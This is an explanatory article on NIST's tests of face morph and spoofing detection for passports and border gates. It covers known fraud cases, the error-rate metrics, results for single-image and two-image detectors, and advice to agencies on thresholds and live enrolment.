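# Patrick Grother and NIST's tests of face morph detection and presentation attack detection

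## What are face morphs and spoofing attacks, and how does NIST test defences against them?

A face morph is a single photograph that blends photographs of two or more people, so that each of them can pass as the person shown. Morphs are most worrying in passports. If an applicant submits a morph of herself and another person, and the passport office accepts it, the office issues a genuine document that both people can use. A border officer will probably let either of them through, because both resemble the photo. A face recognition system accepts a traveller if the similarity score between the passport photo and a live photo is high enough, and with a morph it often is for both people. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, tests whether software can detect morphs. It runs a separate test for detecting spoofing, where someone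 puts a mask, a print or a screen in front of a camera instead of a live face.

*The Magic Passport* (2014), by Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni of the University of Bologna, introduced the passport scheme to the academic literature. It presents the scheme through a story about a wanted criminal who cannot travel on his own passport and calls a good friend. The scheme exploits the fact that applicants supply their own photos. *Updates on Face Morphing* (Ngan, 2024) warned that this left the US application process, like those of many other countries, open to manipulated photos. A country that photographs its own applicants still has to process visitors with passports from countries that do not.

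### The cases that have come to light

In 2018 an activist from the German art collective Peng! obtained a real German passport with a photo that was half her own face and half that of Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. By her account in Vice's *German Art Activists Get Passport Using Digitally Altered Photo of Two Women*, officials never mentioned fraud when she applied in person at a government office in Berlin. The interior ministry called it a one-off and saw no "systematic manipulation of photos". Vice also reports that in 2010 twelve members of the Czech art group Ztohoven merged their ID pictures and lived as one another. Both protests showed that an office would issue a document with a blended photo, but the Berlin one did not test whether a second person could cross a border with the passport.

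The Slovenian cases did test that. Matjaž Torkar of Slovenia's interior ministry presented them in November 2022 at NIST's International Face Performance Conference. According to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022), the cases came to light in 2020, when the authorities caught several passengers on one flight. The passengers had already passed through automatic border gates, but an alert Polish border guard noticed one of them. They wanted refugee status in Canada and had paid between 15,000 and 30,000 euros each. In written answers to the audience, recorded in NIST's *Q and A Log Day3* (2022), Torkar explained that a crime group started with its customers and then looked for Slovenian citizens who resembled each one. Investigators confirmed that all the cases involved morphs. For two passports, they also matched the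 fingerprints stored in the chip to those of the real owner, which helped them prosecute the owner.

In *Morphing Attack Detection* (2023), the biometrics researcher Christoph Busch cites a September 2021 report by Torkar that the airport police in Ljubljana had detected more than 40 morphing cases in twelve months. Busch describes the passport applicants in his slides as Albanian citizens, but Torkar answered that the owners were Slovenian. Torkar's ministry had the identities of both owners and users, so his version is probably right.

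Nobody knows how many morphs are in circulation. Ngan and Grother (2025) note in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that prevalence is hard to estimate without technical means of detection, and that ordinary border and immigration work exposed the known cases. iMARS, an EU-funded research project, surveyed 20 agencies in 19 countries. About half had never found a morph and the rest had found between one and five, mostly by eye, according to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*. Slovenia's 40 in a year is far above that range. Fraud may really be concentrated there, or the Slovenian police may just have started looking.

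### Where each attack enters

A morph enters the system when somebody applies for a document. By the time of the border check, it is already the official reference photo, and the traveller can show the camera a live, undisguised face. Software that looks for masks and screens therefore can't detect the attack at the border.

In a presentation attack, commonly called spoofing, someone shows a biometric system's camera an artefact or an altered face, either to pass as another person or to avoid recognition. Detecting these attacks is called presentation attack detection (PAD). In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a digital image or video into the system as if the camera had just taken it. Injection is mainly a worry for remote identity checks, where people use their own phones, and NIST's presentation attack test does not cover it.

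An applicant can also combine a morph with a spoofing attack. A passport photo booth sends its pictures straight to the agency, which should keep morphs out, but an applicant might hold up a tablet displaying a morph. Ngan and Grother therefore trust unattended booths only if they include adequate presentation attack detection. For phone apps, they also want defences against injection.

### Grother, Ngan and the reports

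Patrick Grother is the NIST scientist responsible for biometric standards and testing. The Biometrics Institute says he leads the agency's evaluations of face and iris recognition and co-chairs its face conference. Mei Ngan, another NIST scientist, leads the work on morphs. She is the first author of the morph reports, with Grother second, and she usually presents the results in public.

NIST opened the morph test in June 2018 as part of its Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) and released a draft report in September 2019. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020), published in March 2020 as NISTIR 8292, was the first formal edition and set out the method that later editions build on. NISTIR 8430 (July 2022) covered a different approach, in which an agency searches its database of old photos for the face in a new application and looks for odd patterns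 in the matches. *FRVT MORPH* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2022) summarised this approach for a conference that November. NIST IR 8491 (September 2023) reported on presentation attack detection. NIST IR 8584 (August 2025), by Ngan and Grother, gives advice to agencies that want to use a morph detector.

In 2023 NIST split FRVT into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), for tests of identity, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE), for other kinds of image analysis. Morph detection and presentation attack detection belong to FATE. The morph test was still running in May 2026, when Ngan presented an update. NIST had recently added morphs made with two methods based on diffusion models, a type of image-generating AI, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*.

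### How a test runs

Any developer in the world can take part for free. NIST allows one submission to the morph test every four months, according to its web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, since updated). The developer sends a compiled software library, which NIST links to its own test program and runs on its own computers. A validation package lets both sides confirm that the software gives the same output at NIST as it did on the developer's computers. NIST tests the software as a black box, measuring what it does with each image without examining how. The images are sequestered, so developers never see them or train on them. NIST publishes the error rates under each developer's name. The first participants were universities (Darmstadt, Bologna and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology), and companies such as Idemia and secunet joined later.

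Developers can enter two kinds of detector:

- In single-image detection, the software receives only the suspected morph, as a passport office does when a new application arrives. It has to rely on traces that blending leaves in the picture.
- In two-image detection, it also receives a trusted photo of the person presenting the document, such as the live picture from a border gate. It can then compare the two faces.

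For every image or pair, the software returns a yes-or-no decision and a confidence score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means a morph is more likely.

The 2020 edition sorted the test morphs into three tiers. The lowest tier held 1,183 crude morphs from a public website, with visible flaws. The middle tier held morphs made by automated methods from the research literature, which can produce thousands of images. The top tier held high-quality morphs, including 323 that people made with commercial tools and 61 that NIST had printed and scanned, as happens to photos in postal applications. The sets of bona fide photos (genuine photos of one person) were much larger, with 1,047,389 police mugshots and 871,984 visa portraits. NIST needs that many to measure low false alarm rates. The small morph sets give coarser results. In the set of 61, one photo changes the result by 1.6 percentage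 points, so small differences between detectors on that set mean little.

### Two error rates and one threshold

The miss rate is the share of attacks that a detector accepts as genuine, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine photos that it flags as attacks. NIST took its original terms for these rates from the standard for testing presentation attack detection. In its tables, NIST calls the miss rate APCER (later MACER for morphs) and the false alarm rate BPCER (BSCER in the morph reports since June 2025).

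Both rates depend on a threshold T, the score at which the detector raises an alarm:

- miss rate at T = morphs that score below T ÷ all morphs
- false alarm rate at T = bona fide photos that score T or more ÷ all bona fide photos

Suppose a detector gives ten bona fide photos the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.75, and gives five morphs the scores 0.42, 0.52, 0.65, 0.85 and 0.95. (The numbers are invented.) The results at three thresholds are:

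| Threshold | Bona fide photos flagged | False alarm rate | Morphs missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.60 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 3 of 5 | 60% |

Every row shows the same detector. Because the two groups of scores overlap, no threshold brings both rates to zero, and a miss rate can't be interpreted without the corresponding false alarm rate. NIST therefore compares detectors' miss rates at a fixed false alarm rate, usually 1%. It chose a low rate because almost everyone who applies for a passport submits an honest photo, and staff have to review each false alarm.

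The developer's own yes-or-no decision is not enough, as the results of one Norwegian algorithm show. It missed practically all the website morphs and raised practically no false alarms at the threshold its developers had built in. When Ngan and colleagues used its scores instead and allowed a 10% false alarm rate on mugshots, it caught about a third of the morphs.

Neither rate includes images that the software fails to process, which NIST reports separately. An early algorithm from Darmstadt could not process 29% of the mugshots. At a border, each such failure might send a traveller to a second check.

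### What a laboratory test leaves out

NIST runs submitted algorithms on archived images, so its tests don't cover a traveller standing in bad light at a gate or an officer checking the passport after the software raises an alarm. Ngan and colleagues warn in a disclaimer that their results "should not be construed as indicating how well these systems would perform in applications". Some of the images do come close to real conditions. In one set, the trusted photos are webcam pictures that staff took under time pressure, with tilted heads and furniture in the background.

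The archive's big advantage is that NIST knows which photos are morphs. At the 2022 conference, an attendee, Richard Vorder Bruegge, wrote that legislators and others were calling for tests in operational settings, and asked how anyone could do that without data for which the truth is known. The log contains no answer. Investigators can check the alarms that an airport's detector raises, but the airport cannot count the morphs that passed unnoticed, so it cannot calculate a miss rate unless it plants morphs of its own.

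In *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations*, presented at the same conference series in April 2025, Grother (2025) argued for laboratory benchmarks because they are independent, repeatable and open to all, and measure both an algorithm's accuracy and its rank against others. He gave an example from ordinary face recognition, where the share of genuine pairs that algorithms wrongly rejected had fallen from 28% to under 0.2% over the years of testing, with the false match rate held at one in a million. An agency that still runs an old algorithm takes a risk that it could avoid by updating, and a benchmark on common data makes that risk visible.

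This is a good argument for using benchmarks to choose software, but a weaker one for using them to predict the error rates an agency will see at its own gates. Grother's list of planned publications included a guideline to connect laboratory tests with deployed ones. It also included a separate item on the operational use of morph detectors, which NIST IR 8584 covered four months later. Ngan and Grother advise agencies in that report to take a first estimate from outside evaluations such as NIST's and then adjust it with tests in their own operations.

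## How well do face recognition and detection software withstand morphed photos?

Face recognition software withstands morphs poorly, and more accurate algorithms tend to be more vulnerable. Separate detection software has improved a lot since 2019. It now catches most of the morphs in NIST's tests when it can compare the suspected morph with a trusted photo. Without a trusted photo, it still does poorly on blending methods absent from its training data.

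### Why a morph matches both people

Face recognition software converts each photo into a template, a list of numbers describing the face, and computes a similarity score from two templates. Photos of the same person usually score high and photos of two strangers score low. The operator sets a threshold in between, low enough to admit people who have aged or who are standing in bad light. A morph has features of both contributors, so it scores far higher with each of them than a stranger's photo would. Ngan and colleagues plotted the scores for four leading algorithms in 2020. The morph scores overlapped with the scores for photos of the same person, and many were above a threshold that only one pair of strangers in 1,000 would reach.

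A stricter match threshold may not help much against morphs. Grother (2025), in *Biometrics for Digital Identity*, shows a morph that an Idemia algorithm matched to both contributors. Fewer than one pair of strangers in two million would score as high as either match.

NIST describes each recognition algorithm with two rates:

- MMPMR (mated morph presentation match rate) = morphs that match both contributors ÷ all morphs
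- FNMR (false non-match rate) = genuine pairs that the software rejects ÷ all genuine pairs

For both rates, NIST sets the threshold so that one in 10,000 pairs of strangers matches by mistake. A morph counts towards the MMPMR only if the lower of its two scores clears the threshold. For example, if the threshold were 0.60, a morph that scored 0.80 with one contributor and 0.55 with the other would not count, because only one of them could use the passport. A good algorithm would have low values for both rates.

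### Accurate algorithms are often the vulnerable ones

In results that Ngan and colleagues presented in November 2022, an algorithm from the Japanese developer Cybercore rejected under 1% of genuine pairs but matched 24% of the morphs to both people whose faces were combined. A Russian algorithm, tinkoff-001, matched 11% of the morphs but rejected 2.4% of genuine pairs.

NIST also accepts recognition algorithms designed to resist morphs. One of these, visteam_001, matched only 4.8% of morphs to both people (its MMPMR), but it rejected 11.2% of genuine pairs, which at a border gate would be about one honest traveller in nine. A second algorithm from the same developer, which the slides call generic, rejected only 1.2% of genuine pairs but matched 39% of the morphs to both people.

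Biometric Update reported from the same conference that the more accurate algorithms tend to be particularly vulnerable, probably because accuracy in face recognition largely means tolerance of change. *NIST Symposium*, a 2024 set of slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson, gives the example of two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while algorithms from 2021 and 2022 matched them strongly. Software that gives a high score despite five years of ageing will probably also do so when half the face belongs to somebody else. According to the slides, every modern algorithm NIST has tested is vulnerable to morphs, as are the systems in use that other parts of the US government have tested.

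At a workshop in May 2026, Ngan showed graphs for algorithms from five leading developers: Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Neurotechnology and ROC. Over seven years the algorithms' ordinary errors had fallen markedly, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little if at all, according to Biometric Update.

Annalisa Franco of the University of Bologna was a little more hopeful the day before. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* reports that her early results suggest recognition systems are getting better at resisting morphs, though the attacks are evolving too. Franco uses a newer measure, Morphing Attack Potential, from the 2025 standard ISO/IEC 20059. It counts how many photos of the contributors a morph matches and on how many recognition systems. Unlike the MMPMR, it reflects the fact that an attacker may need to pass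 several checks on systems he knows nothing about. The two findings rest on different measures, so both could be right. But Franco's work is at an early stage, and NIST has seven years of submissions from the main vendors, so Ngan's finding deserves more weight for now.

Ngan hopes that if developers work on "the twins problem", the morphing problem "may naturally go away". Current software often cannot tell twins apart, or even siblings. Grother shows photos of Ngan and her sister that algorithms from Idemia and Paravision both accepted as the same person. To separate twins, an algorithm would have to use small differences that it now ignores, and these might also separate a traveller from a morphed photo that is only half his. The argument is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it works. A face may well change more in ten years than twins differ from each other, in which case a stricter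 algorithm would reject honest travellers, as visteam_001 did.

### Detection from a single photo

Because face recognition software lets morphs through, NIST tests separate morph detectors on three tiers of morphs: crude ones from a website, automated ones, and high-quality ones. The variety of methods within the tiers matters as much as their increasing difficulty. In 2020 the main sets in the middle tier each held between 171 and 12,752 morphs and came from several research groups. Some methods averaged two whole photos, while others blended only the face and kept one person's hair and background. The top tier included 108 morphs from the University of Lincoln, as well as the hand-made and the printed ones. By 2022 NIST had added morphs from a generative neural network.

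In their single-image results of July 2020, Ngan and colleagues reported miss rates above 88% for all algorithms on all sets at a false alarm rate of 1%, with one exception. The University of Bologna's algorithm missed only 5% of 2,464 morphs made with a method that Bologna had published. The source photos were sequestered, so the algorithm had never processed those faces, but its developers knew the blending method well. On three other sets, including the Lincoln morphs, it was still the best single-image detector, but it missed about 90% of the morphs, and it missed practically all of the website and hand-made ones. NIST measured false alarms on the same million mugshots each time, so the threshold stayed the same and only the morphs changed.

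Even the 5% may make the algorithm look better than it is. At its developers' built-in threshold, it also flagged 64% of the genuine photos used to make those morphs, compared with 9% of the mugshots. It may have been reacting partly to something other than morphing, such as how the photos were taken or stored.

Detection was less accurate after photos were printed and scanned, which removes most of the digital traces of blending and adds new patterns. At its built-in threshold, the Bologna algorithm missed almost none of the Bologna morphs as digital files, but it missed 49% of a subset after printing and scanning. Most of the other algorithms instead flagged nearly every printed photo, whether morphed or genuine. Two of Darmstadt's caught all the printed morphs but also flagged every genuine printed photo they could process.

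NIST used a 10% false alarm rate for this test, because 64 genuine photos are too few to measure a rate of 1%. At that 10% rate, the best algorithm missed 18% of the morphs and Bologna's missed 33%.

Image size also affects morph detection. NIST made nearly 20,000 morphs and tested them at five sizes, from 75 to 1,200 pixels between the eyes. Some algorithms became more accurate with larger images, though the gains shrank above 600 pixels. But at a fixed threshold, larger images produced fewer false alarms and more misses. An agency that sets its threshold using small photos and then switches to large ones could therefore miss more morphs, even though the software appears unchanged.

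This is because single-image detectors look for traces of blending, such as odd edges around the iris and nostrils or skin texture that changes across the face. Each blending method leaves different traces, and a detector mostly learns the ones in its training examples.

Five years later, the best detectors had become far better on familiar morphing methods but were still weak on unfamiliar ones. In August 2025, NIST announced that the best single-image detectors could catch up to 100% of morphs at a 1% false alarm rate if they had trained on examples from the same software. On unfamiliar software, the share could fall well below 40%. A passport office usually doesn't know which software an applicant might have used, so it can't count on the higher detection rate.

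### Detection with a second photo

Two-image detectors depend much less on the blending method. Ngan and Grother explain that these detectors usually build on face recognition technology and compare the identity information in the two photos, so they rely less on artefacts. Unlike a genuine passport photo, a morph combines the face in the live picture with someone else's, whatever software blended it.

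This technology can expose morphs that fool recognition systems. The threshold at an ordinary border gate only has to keep out strangers, and a morph scores well above most strangers. Developers can instead train a detector on the differences between genuine pairs and pairs that include a morph.

The approach already looked promising in 2020. A Darmstadt algorithm called hdaarcface missed between 2% and 16% of the morphs in six sets when Ngan and colleagues allowed a 10% false alarm rate. No single-image detector did nearly as well across the sets. But hdaarcface missed nearly all the morphs at a 1% false alarm rate.

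According to Grother, these detectors fail when the two contributors look alike, because there is little difference to find, and raise false alarms when the traveller has aged since the passport photo. The false alarm rate also depends heavily on which genuine photos are used. At its built-in threshold, hdaarcface flagged 2% of genuine pairs in one set of portraits, but 38% of the mugshot pairs and 30% of the visa portraits that NIST had paired with webcam pictures.

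### Progress on the hand-made morphs

The 323 hand-made morphs in the top tier provide the clearest record of progress. NIST has repeatedly tested detectors on them, with the same million mugshots as bona fide photos. The table gives the lowest miss rate at a 1% false alarm rate, from the 2020 report and the 2022 slides of Ngan and colleagues.

| Results from | Best detector | Type | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
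| September 2019 | None (all four tied) | Both types | 100% |
| July 2020 | Darmstadt's hdabsif_004 | Two-image | 94% |
| September 2021 | Norwegian University of Science and Technology's ntnussl_002 | Single-image | 98.5% |
| November 2022 | secunet_002 | Two-image | 35.7% |

The apparent setback in 2021 is probably not real. The 2021 results put the Darmstadt detector at 100% instead of 94%, so NIST may have recalculated its figures, though it doesn't explain the change in the slides. Detectors caught hardly any of these morphs before 2022, and the Norwegian one found about five of the 323.

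The German company secunet then found more than 200 of the morphed photos with a newer version of its software. The earlier version, secunet_001, had missed all of them. The best single-image detector in 2022 still missed 95.4%.

secunet_002 missed between 9% and 36% of morphs at a 1% false alarm rate across all the sets NIST showed for it in 2022. At a 0.1% false alarm rate, it missed every morph. This means that in a set of about a million genuine photos, at least a thousand scored as high as the most suspicious morph. Ngan presented this as the next challenge for developers.

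In May 2025, Grother reported that the next version, secunet_003, detected four of every five morphs while falsely flagging one in 200 genuine photos. Its results were fairly similar across blending methods. Three months later, NIST gave a range of 72% to 90% for the best two-image detectors.

In May 2026 Ngan said that one of the leading two-image detectors would catch roughly 72% of morphs with one false alarm in a hundred, and argued that the best systems were very close to being useful in operations. Biometric Update does not say which morphs the 72% refers to. The figure equals the bottom of NIST's 2025 range, so it may describe a hard set of morphs or be a cautious summary. It therefore can't be added to the table as a later result, and it doesn't show that detectors got worse after 2025.

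### Reading a vendor's figure

On its product page, secunet advertises a "94% detection rate" in NIST's test. That figure is for hand-made morphs, at a false alarm rate of about 4%, as secunet notes on the page. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, which NIST usually uses for comparisons, the detector caught 82%. This is within the 72% to 90% range NIST gave for the best two-image detectors, so the claim is believable, but the 82% is the better figure for a buyer to compare with other products' results. If the test set is still the one in the table, the miss rate has roughly halved, from 35.7% in 2022 to 18%.

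The iMARS project tested its detectors on the University of Bologna's evaluation platform and met its targets in every benchmark, according to Biometric Update's *Morph attack assessment platform image quality research results encouraging*. The project allowed false alarm rates of up to 8% for single-image detectors and 6% for two-image detectors. The single-image detectors missed at most 10% of morphs, a far lower rate than any in NIST's results for unfamiliar morphing methods. These results don't contradict NIST's, because the images and false alarm rates were different, and they don't show how the same detectors would do at a 1% false alarm rate.

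NIST has also changed the false alarm rate at which it compares detectors. The leaderboard on its *FATE MORPH* page, updated in January 2026 to include secunet_004, ranks them at 0.3% rather than 1%. The same software will usually miss more morphs at the lower rate. The 0.3% rate is closer to what a busy agency would need, and it lies in the range where secunet_002 went from catching most morphs to catching none.

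### Diffusion morphs and demorphing

The two diffusion-based methods NIST recently added test whether detectors can keep up with new kinds of morphs. At the May 2026 workshop, Kiran Raja of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology said that diffusion morphs were the hardest to detect in his tests. They lack some of the flaws that older methods leave. Biometric Update reports that Raja wants developers to include them in training data. That should help with these methods, but single-image detectors would still be vulnerable to future ones. Ngan still listed unfamiliar morphs as a challenge for single-image detectors in an update the following day.

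Marija Ivanovska of the University of Ljubljana and her team trained a detection model, SelfMAD, on artificial versions of the traces that morphing leaves, without using any actual morphs. The team found that this improved results on unfamiliar and high-quality morphs.

Researchers are also trying short videos from border gates for two-image detection. With several frames, a detector can give less weight to the blurred or badly lit ones, which often cause errors. A 2026 competition drew 24 valid entries with promising results, but Nicolò Di Domenico of the University of Bologna said the field needs more large datasets.

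NIST has also opened a track for demorphing, which tries to recover images of the original people from a morph. The problem has no unique solution from the morph alone, because many pairs of faces could produce the same blend. A trusted photo of one contributor supplies one of the faces, but the software still has to estimate how much each face contributed and which method blended them.

Raul Ismayilov of the University of Twente presented one such system, SFDemorpher, at the May workshop. It uses the trusted photo to reconstruct the face of the other person in the morph. If the document photo is genuine, the output should show the same person again. If a passport office holds an older, trusted photo of the applicant, the recovered face would be that of the person who plans to travel on the document but is not named in the application.

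## What should a passport office or border agency do with an imperfect morph detector?

An agency can use an imperfect detector to choose which photos deserve a closer look, but it shouldn't let the software refuse people on its own. Almost all travellers carry genuine photos, so even a low false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than detected morphs. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that travellers make one million border crossings and that 100 of them use a passport with a morph. The detector catches 72% of morphs at a 1% false alarm rate, the performance Ngan gave for a leading two-image detector in May 2026. The results would be:

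- 72 morphs found and 28 missed
- 9,999 false alarms (1% of the 999,900 genuine passports)
- about one correct flag in 140

If an officer needs ten minutes to check each flag, the agency spends about 23 hours of work on every morph it finds.

With 1,000 morphs among the million crossings, the same detector would find 720, miss 280 and raise 9,990 false alarms. About one flag in 15 would be correct, and finding each morph would take two and a half hours of work.

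Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth. Ten of 112 respondents to a survey at NIST's face conference said they had seen more than 200 morphing incidents in 2024, and another six said they had seen at least 50, according to Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing*. No agency in the iMARS survey had found more than five.

### Setting the threshold

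Ngan and Grother advise each agency to set the threshold according to its fraud risk, staff and tolerance for false alarms. A high threshold suits an agency that expects few morphs. An agency that faces more fraud can use a lower one if it is able to investigate more flags.

In their passport office example, the office sets the threshold high enough that its reviewers can handle each day's false alarms. An office with 10,000 applications a day and time to review 20 photos would need a false alarm rate of 0.2% or less. The number of morphs that get through therefore depends on staffing. At such a low false alarm rate, a detector may catch very few morphs, so the office might do better to hire more reviewers.

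Automated border gates already reject some honest travellers by mistake, and adding a morph detector makes them reject more. Ngan and Grother suggest that an agency could compensate by making the gate's face recognition slightly less strict, though this would admit more impostors. That looks like a poor trade where morphs are rare, because a looser match threshold helps anyone travelling on a lookalike's genuine passport and also lets more morphs match.

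They also make a better suggestion for gates, which is to skip morph detection for passports from countries that photograph applicants in person. If half the travellers in the example above had such passports, and all 100 morphs were in the other half, the false alarms would drop to about 5,000. One flag in 70 would then be correct, and the system would miss no more morphs than before.

For remote enrolment, where applicants photograph themselves, Ngan and Grother's example uses a low threshold. Somebody might hold a printed morph up to the camera, and the agency can send anyone it flags to an office for a supervised photo. Honest applicants flagged by mistake must also make the trip, so this only works if there is an office within reach.

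### After a single-image flag

A single-image flag usually comes up when somebody applies for a document. The examiner first looks for visible flaws in the photo. If the applicant sent a digital file, its metadata may contain a date or place that contradicts the application, or the name of a morphing program.

For a renewal, the examiner can also retrieve the applicant's earlier photos. Ngan and Grother recommend comparing each earlier photo with the new one by eye, with face recognition and with a two-image detector, and then searching the whole database for the face. The final steps are to reject the application, keep the documents as evidence of possible fraud, and ask for a new photo from a trusted source.

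An office that rejected every flagged application would turn away mostly honest people, so the earlier checks have to clear most of them. Ngan and Grother suggest that an office might reject an application when several checks point to a morph. But these checks are not independent, because two-image detectors, one-to-one comparisons and database searches all rely on face recognition. An honest applicant who has aged a lot could do badly on all three.

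Inspection by eye has limits too. In *The iMARS Project*, a presentation from the Dutch interior ministry, Ong-de Jong (2025) reported that the project's algorithms outperformed human observers, although training significantly reduced people's errors. An examiner can't rule out a morph just because no flaws are visible, although an impossible-looking iris is good evidence of one.

### After a two-image flag

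A two-image detector usually raises a flag at the border, while the traveller is waiting. An officer takes the traveller aside, checks the passport photo for flaws, and compares the scars, moles and ear shape in it with those in the live picture. The officer also runs a single-image detector if one is available.

The officer then takes a new, high-quality photo and runs the two-image detector on both pairs. The officer repeats the original comparison because the gate may have a different version of the software.

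Face recognition scores provide another check. If M is the passport photo, X the gate photo and Y the new one, Ngan and Grother expect this order:

score(M, X) < score(M, Y) < score(X, Y)

X and Y show the same person on the same day, so they should match best. Y is a better picture than X, so it should match the passport photo better than X does. A genuine passport should produce this order too, so the order alone doesn't reveal a morph. But if the score for M and Y is still unusually low, the passport photo may be a morph. The table gives invented scores for software that normally gives 0.80 or more to two photos of the same person.

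| Case | M and X | M and Y | X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine recent passport, poor gate photo | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Morph in a recent passport | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Genuine passport, nine years old | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.93 |

Taking the new photo clears the traveller whose gate picture was poor. The morph and the nine-year-old passport get nearly the same scores, so a low score is good evidence of a morph only if the passport is much less than ten years old. Injury or plastic surgery can also lower the score. Ngan and Grother stress that an investigator needs to know the normal range of scores, preferably from the agency's own software, cameras and travellers.

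Fingerprints can settle many of these cases if the passport's chip contains them. Fingerprints are much harder to manipulate than a submitted photo because applicants often give them in person.

### Searching the database of old photos

Many passport offices already have face recognition software that compares a photo with every photo on file. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2022, NISTIR 8430) tested whether the results of such a search could reveal a morph.

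The software ranks the people in the database by their similarity to the new photo. In a genuine renewal, the applicant's old photo should come first with a very high score, followed by a stranger with a low one. A morph blends the applicant's face with someone else's, so the top score should be lower. If the other contributor is also in the database, the second score should be fairly high.

The team used eight algorithms and good-quality portraits from immigration offices. They made 40,799 morphs and kept the 21,393 that had fooled all of several face recognition systems, so the test covered only dangerous ones. They searched these morphs and 42,786 genuine photos against databases of 1.6 million people. For each algorithm, they then trained a small neural network on 80% of the searches to tell morphs from genuine photos using only the top two scores from each search. They tested it on the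 other 20% and repeated the process five times with different random splits.

The table shows the share of morphs caught with the best algorithm in each situation.

| Photos in the database | Caught at 0.1% false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One of the applicant | 65% | 77% |
| One of each contributor | 74% | 92% |
| Several of the applicant, or of both contributors | 83% | about 98% |
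| None of either (new application) | 0.2% | not stated |

The results for renewals are promising. At a 0.1% false alarm rate, they were better than those of many two-image detectors NIST had tested by then. If a million renewals included 100 morphs, the 83% detection rate would mean finding 83 of them and raising about 1,000 false alarms, so about one flag in 13 would be correct.

But the choice of algorithm matters. With one photo of the applicant on file, Idemia's algorithm caught 65% of morphs at the lower false alarm rate, while the next best, from NEC, caught 29%. Having one photo of the applicant may also be the most realistic case. The people who bought Slovenian passports, for example, were probably not in Slovenia's own database.

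The right rule also depends on how an office stores its photos, so one office can't simply copy another's. If an office keeps one entry per person, a high second score suggests a morph. If it keeps every old photo as a separate entry, a genuine applicant normally gets two very high scores and a morph gets two slightly lower ones. Ngan and colleagues advise testing the method with morphs made from the office's own photos, then adjusting the threshold as human reviewers confirm or dismiss flags.

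For new applications, the method barely beats flagging photos at random, which would catch 0.1% of morphs at a 0.1% false alarm rate. Neither person in the morph is on file, so morphs and genuine photos both get low scores. The experiment didn't cover a new applicant whose partner in the morph already has a passport, but Ngan and Grother expect a search would then return the partner's photo with a fairly high score.

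The study is a proof of concept. All the morphs came from one program, and the networks were trained and tested on the same kind of images. Genuine photos taken five to ten years apart, a normal gap between passports, also got lower scores, which overlapped more with those of morphs. In May 2026, according to Biometric Update, Ngan still spoke of initial indications that the method shows promise for renewals.

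### Are detectors ready for use?

NIST's descriptions of how ready morph detectors are for use differ slightly. In the web abstract of *Considerations for Implementing Morph Detection in Operations*, Ngan and Grother (2025) write that some detectors are "now accurate enough to have operational utility". In the report's executive summary, they say only that accuracy has improved enough for agencies to weigh it against the risk of morphs and the costs of deployment and errors. Nine months later, Ngan called the best systems very close to delivering operational value, which suggests that they were not yet delivering it. She proposed running them "behind the scenes" and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

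Biometric Update's article on enrolment says experts want a stricter standard, with miss and false alarm rates of about 2% for low-quality morphs, and that the best algorithms are approaching this. The best two-image detectors still missed 10% to 28% of morphs across NIST's sets, though the article's claim may be true of easy morphs. A 2% false alarm rate would double the number of false alarms in the border example.

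A detector with high error rates can still be useful to an officer who has other reasons for suspicion. Biometric Update's *Better policy not just innovation will protect against biometric morph attacks* attributes this argument to a speaker named Neisse. The arithmetic supports it, because if one in 100 travellers under suspicion had a morph, about 42% of the flags from the 72% detector would be correct, compared with under 1% in the general queue.

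A background pilot is probably the right next step for most border agencies. It delays nobody, and the confirmed cases would give the agency a minimum figure for how common morphs are. But anyone it catches will already have crossed the border.

### Taking the photo in a trusted place

Ngan considers detection the second-best defence. She told NIST that the most effective is to give people no opportunity to submit a manipulated photo. An agency can do this through live enrolment, in which an official photographs the applicant at the office. Ngan and Grother also accept photos that trained and vetted photographers send securely to the agency. They place less trust in unattended booths and phone apps, and Ong-de Jong advises against mobile enrolment until it is mature and secure.

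Kalvet, Karlzén and colleagues interviewed passport officials in Sweden, Norway, Kosovo and Estonia for *Live Enrollment for Identity Documents in Europe* (2018). Germany changed its rules later.

| Country | Who takes the passport photo | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | The passport office | 2005 |
| Norway | The passport office | 2005 |
| Kosovo | The passport office | 2008 |
| Estonia | A booth at the office, or the applicant supplies a photo (as of 2018) | 2007 |
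| Germany | The office or a registered photographer | May 2025 |

By 2016 live enrolment was mandatory mainly in Northern and South-Eastern Europe, while France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom had not introduced it. The European Union has not required it. In its June 2025 rules on identity cards, *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1208*, the Council of the European Union wrote only that member states "could consider" it.

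Sweden has the longest record of live enrolment. *Benefits with live enrollment in Sweden* (Österlindh, 2024), a presentation from the Swedish police, reports that passports now arrive in one week instead of two to four. The fee was 40 euros at the start, about what applicants had paid in total before. But the number of offices fell from 260 to 110, which probably means longer journeys for some people. Österlindh also says live enrolment eliminated morphs from applications, but gives no figures. Kalvet and colleagues found that none of the four countries they studied had set measurable targets, and they found no public assessments of the benefits.

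The drawbacks are easier to see. Photographers lose income, and citizens abroad may struggle to reach an office, though Sweden had equipped its embassies by 2009. Sweden and Norway also found that weak competition among suppliers could mean high prices for poor equipment.

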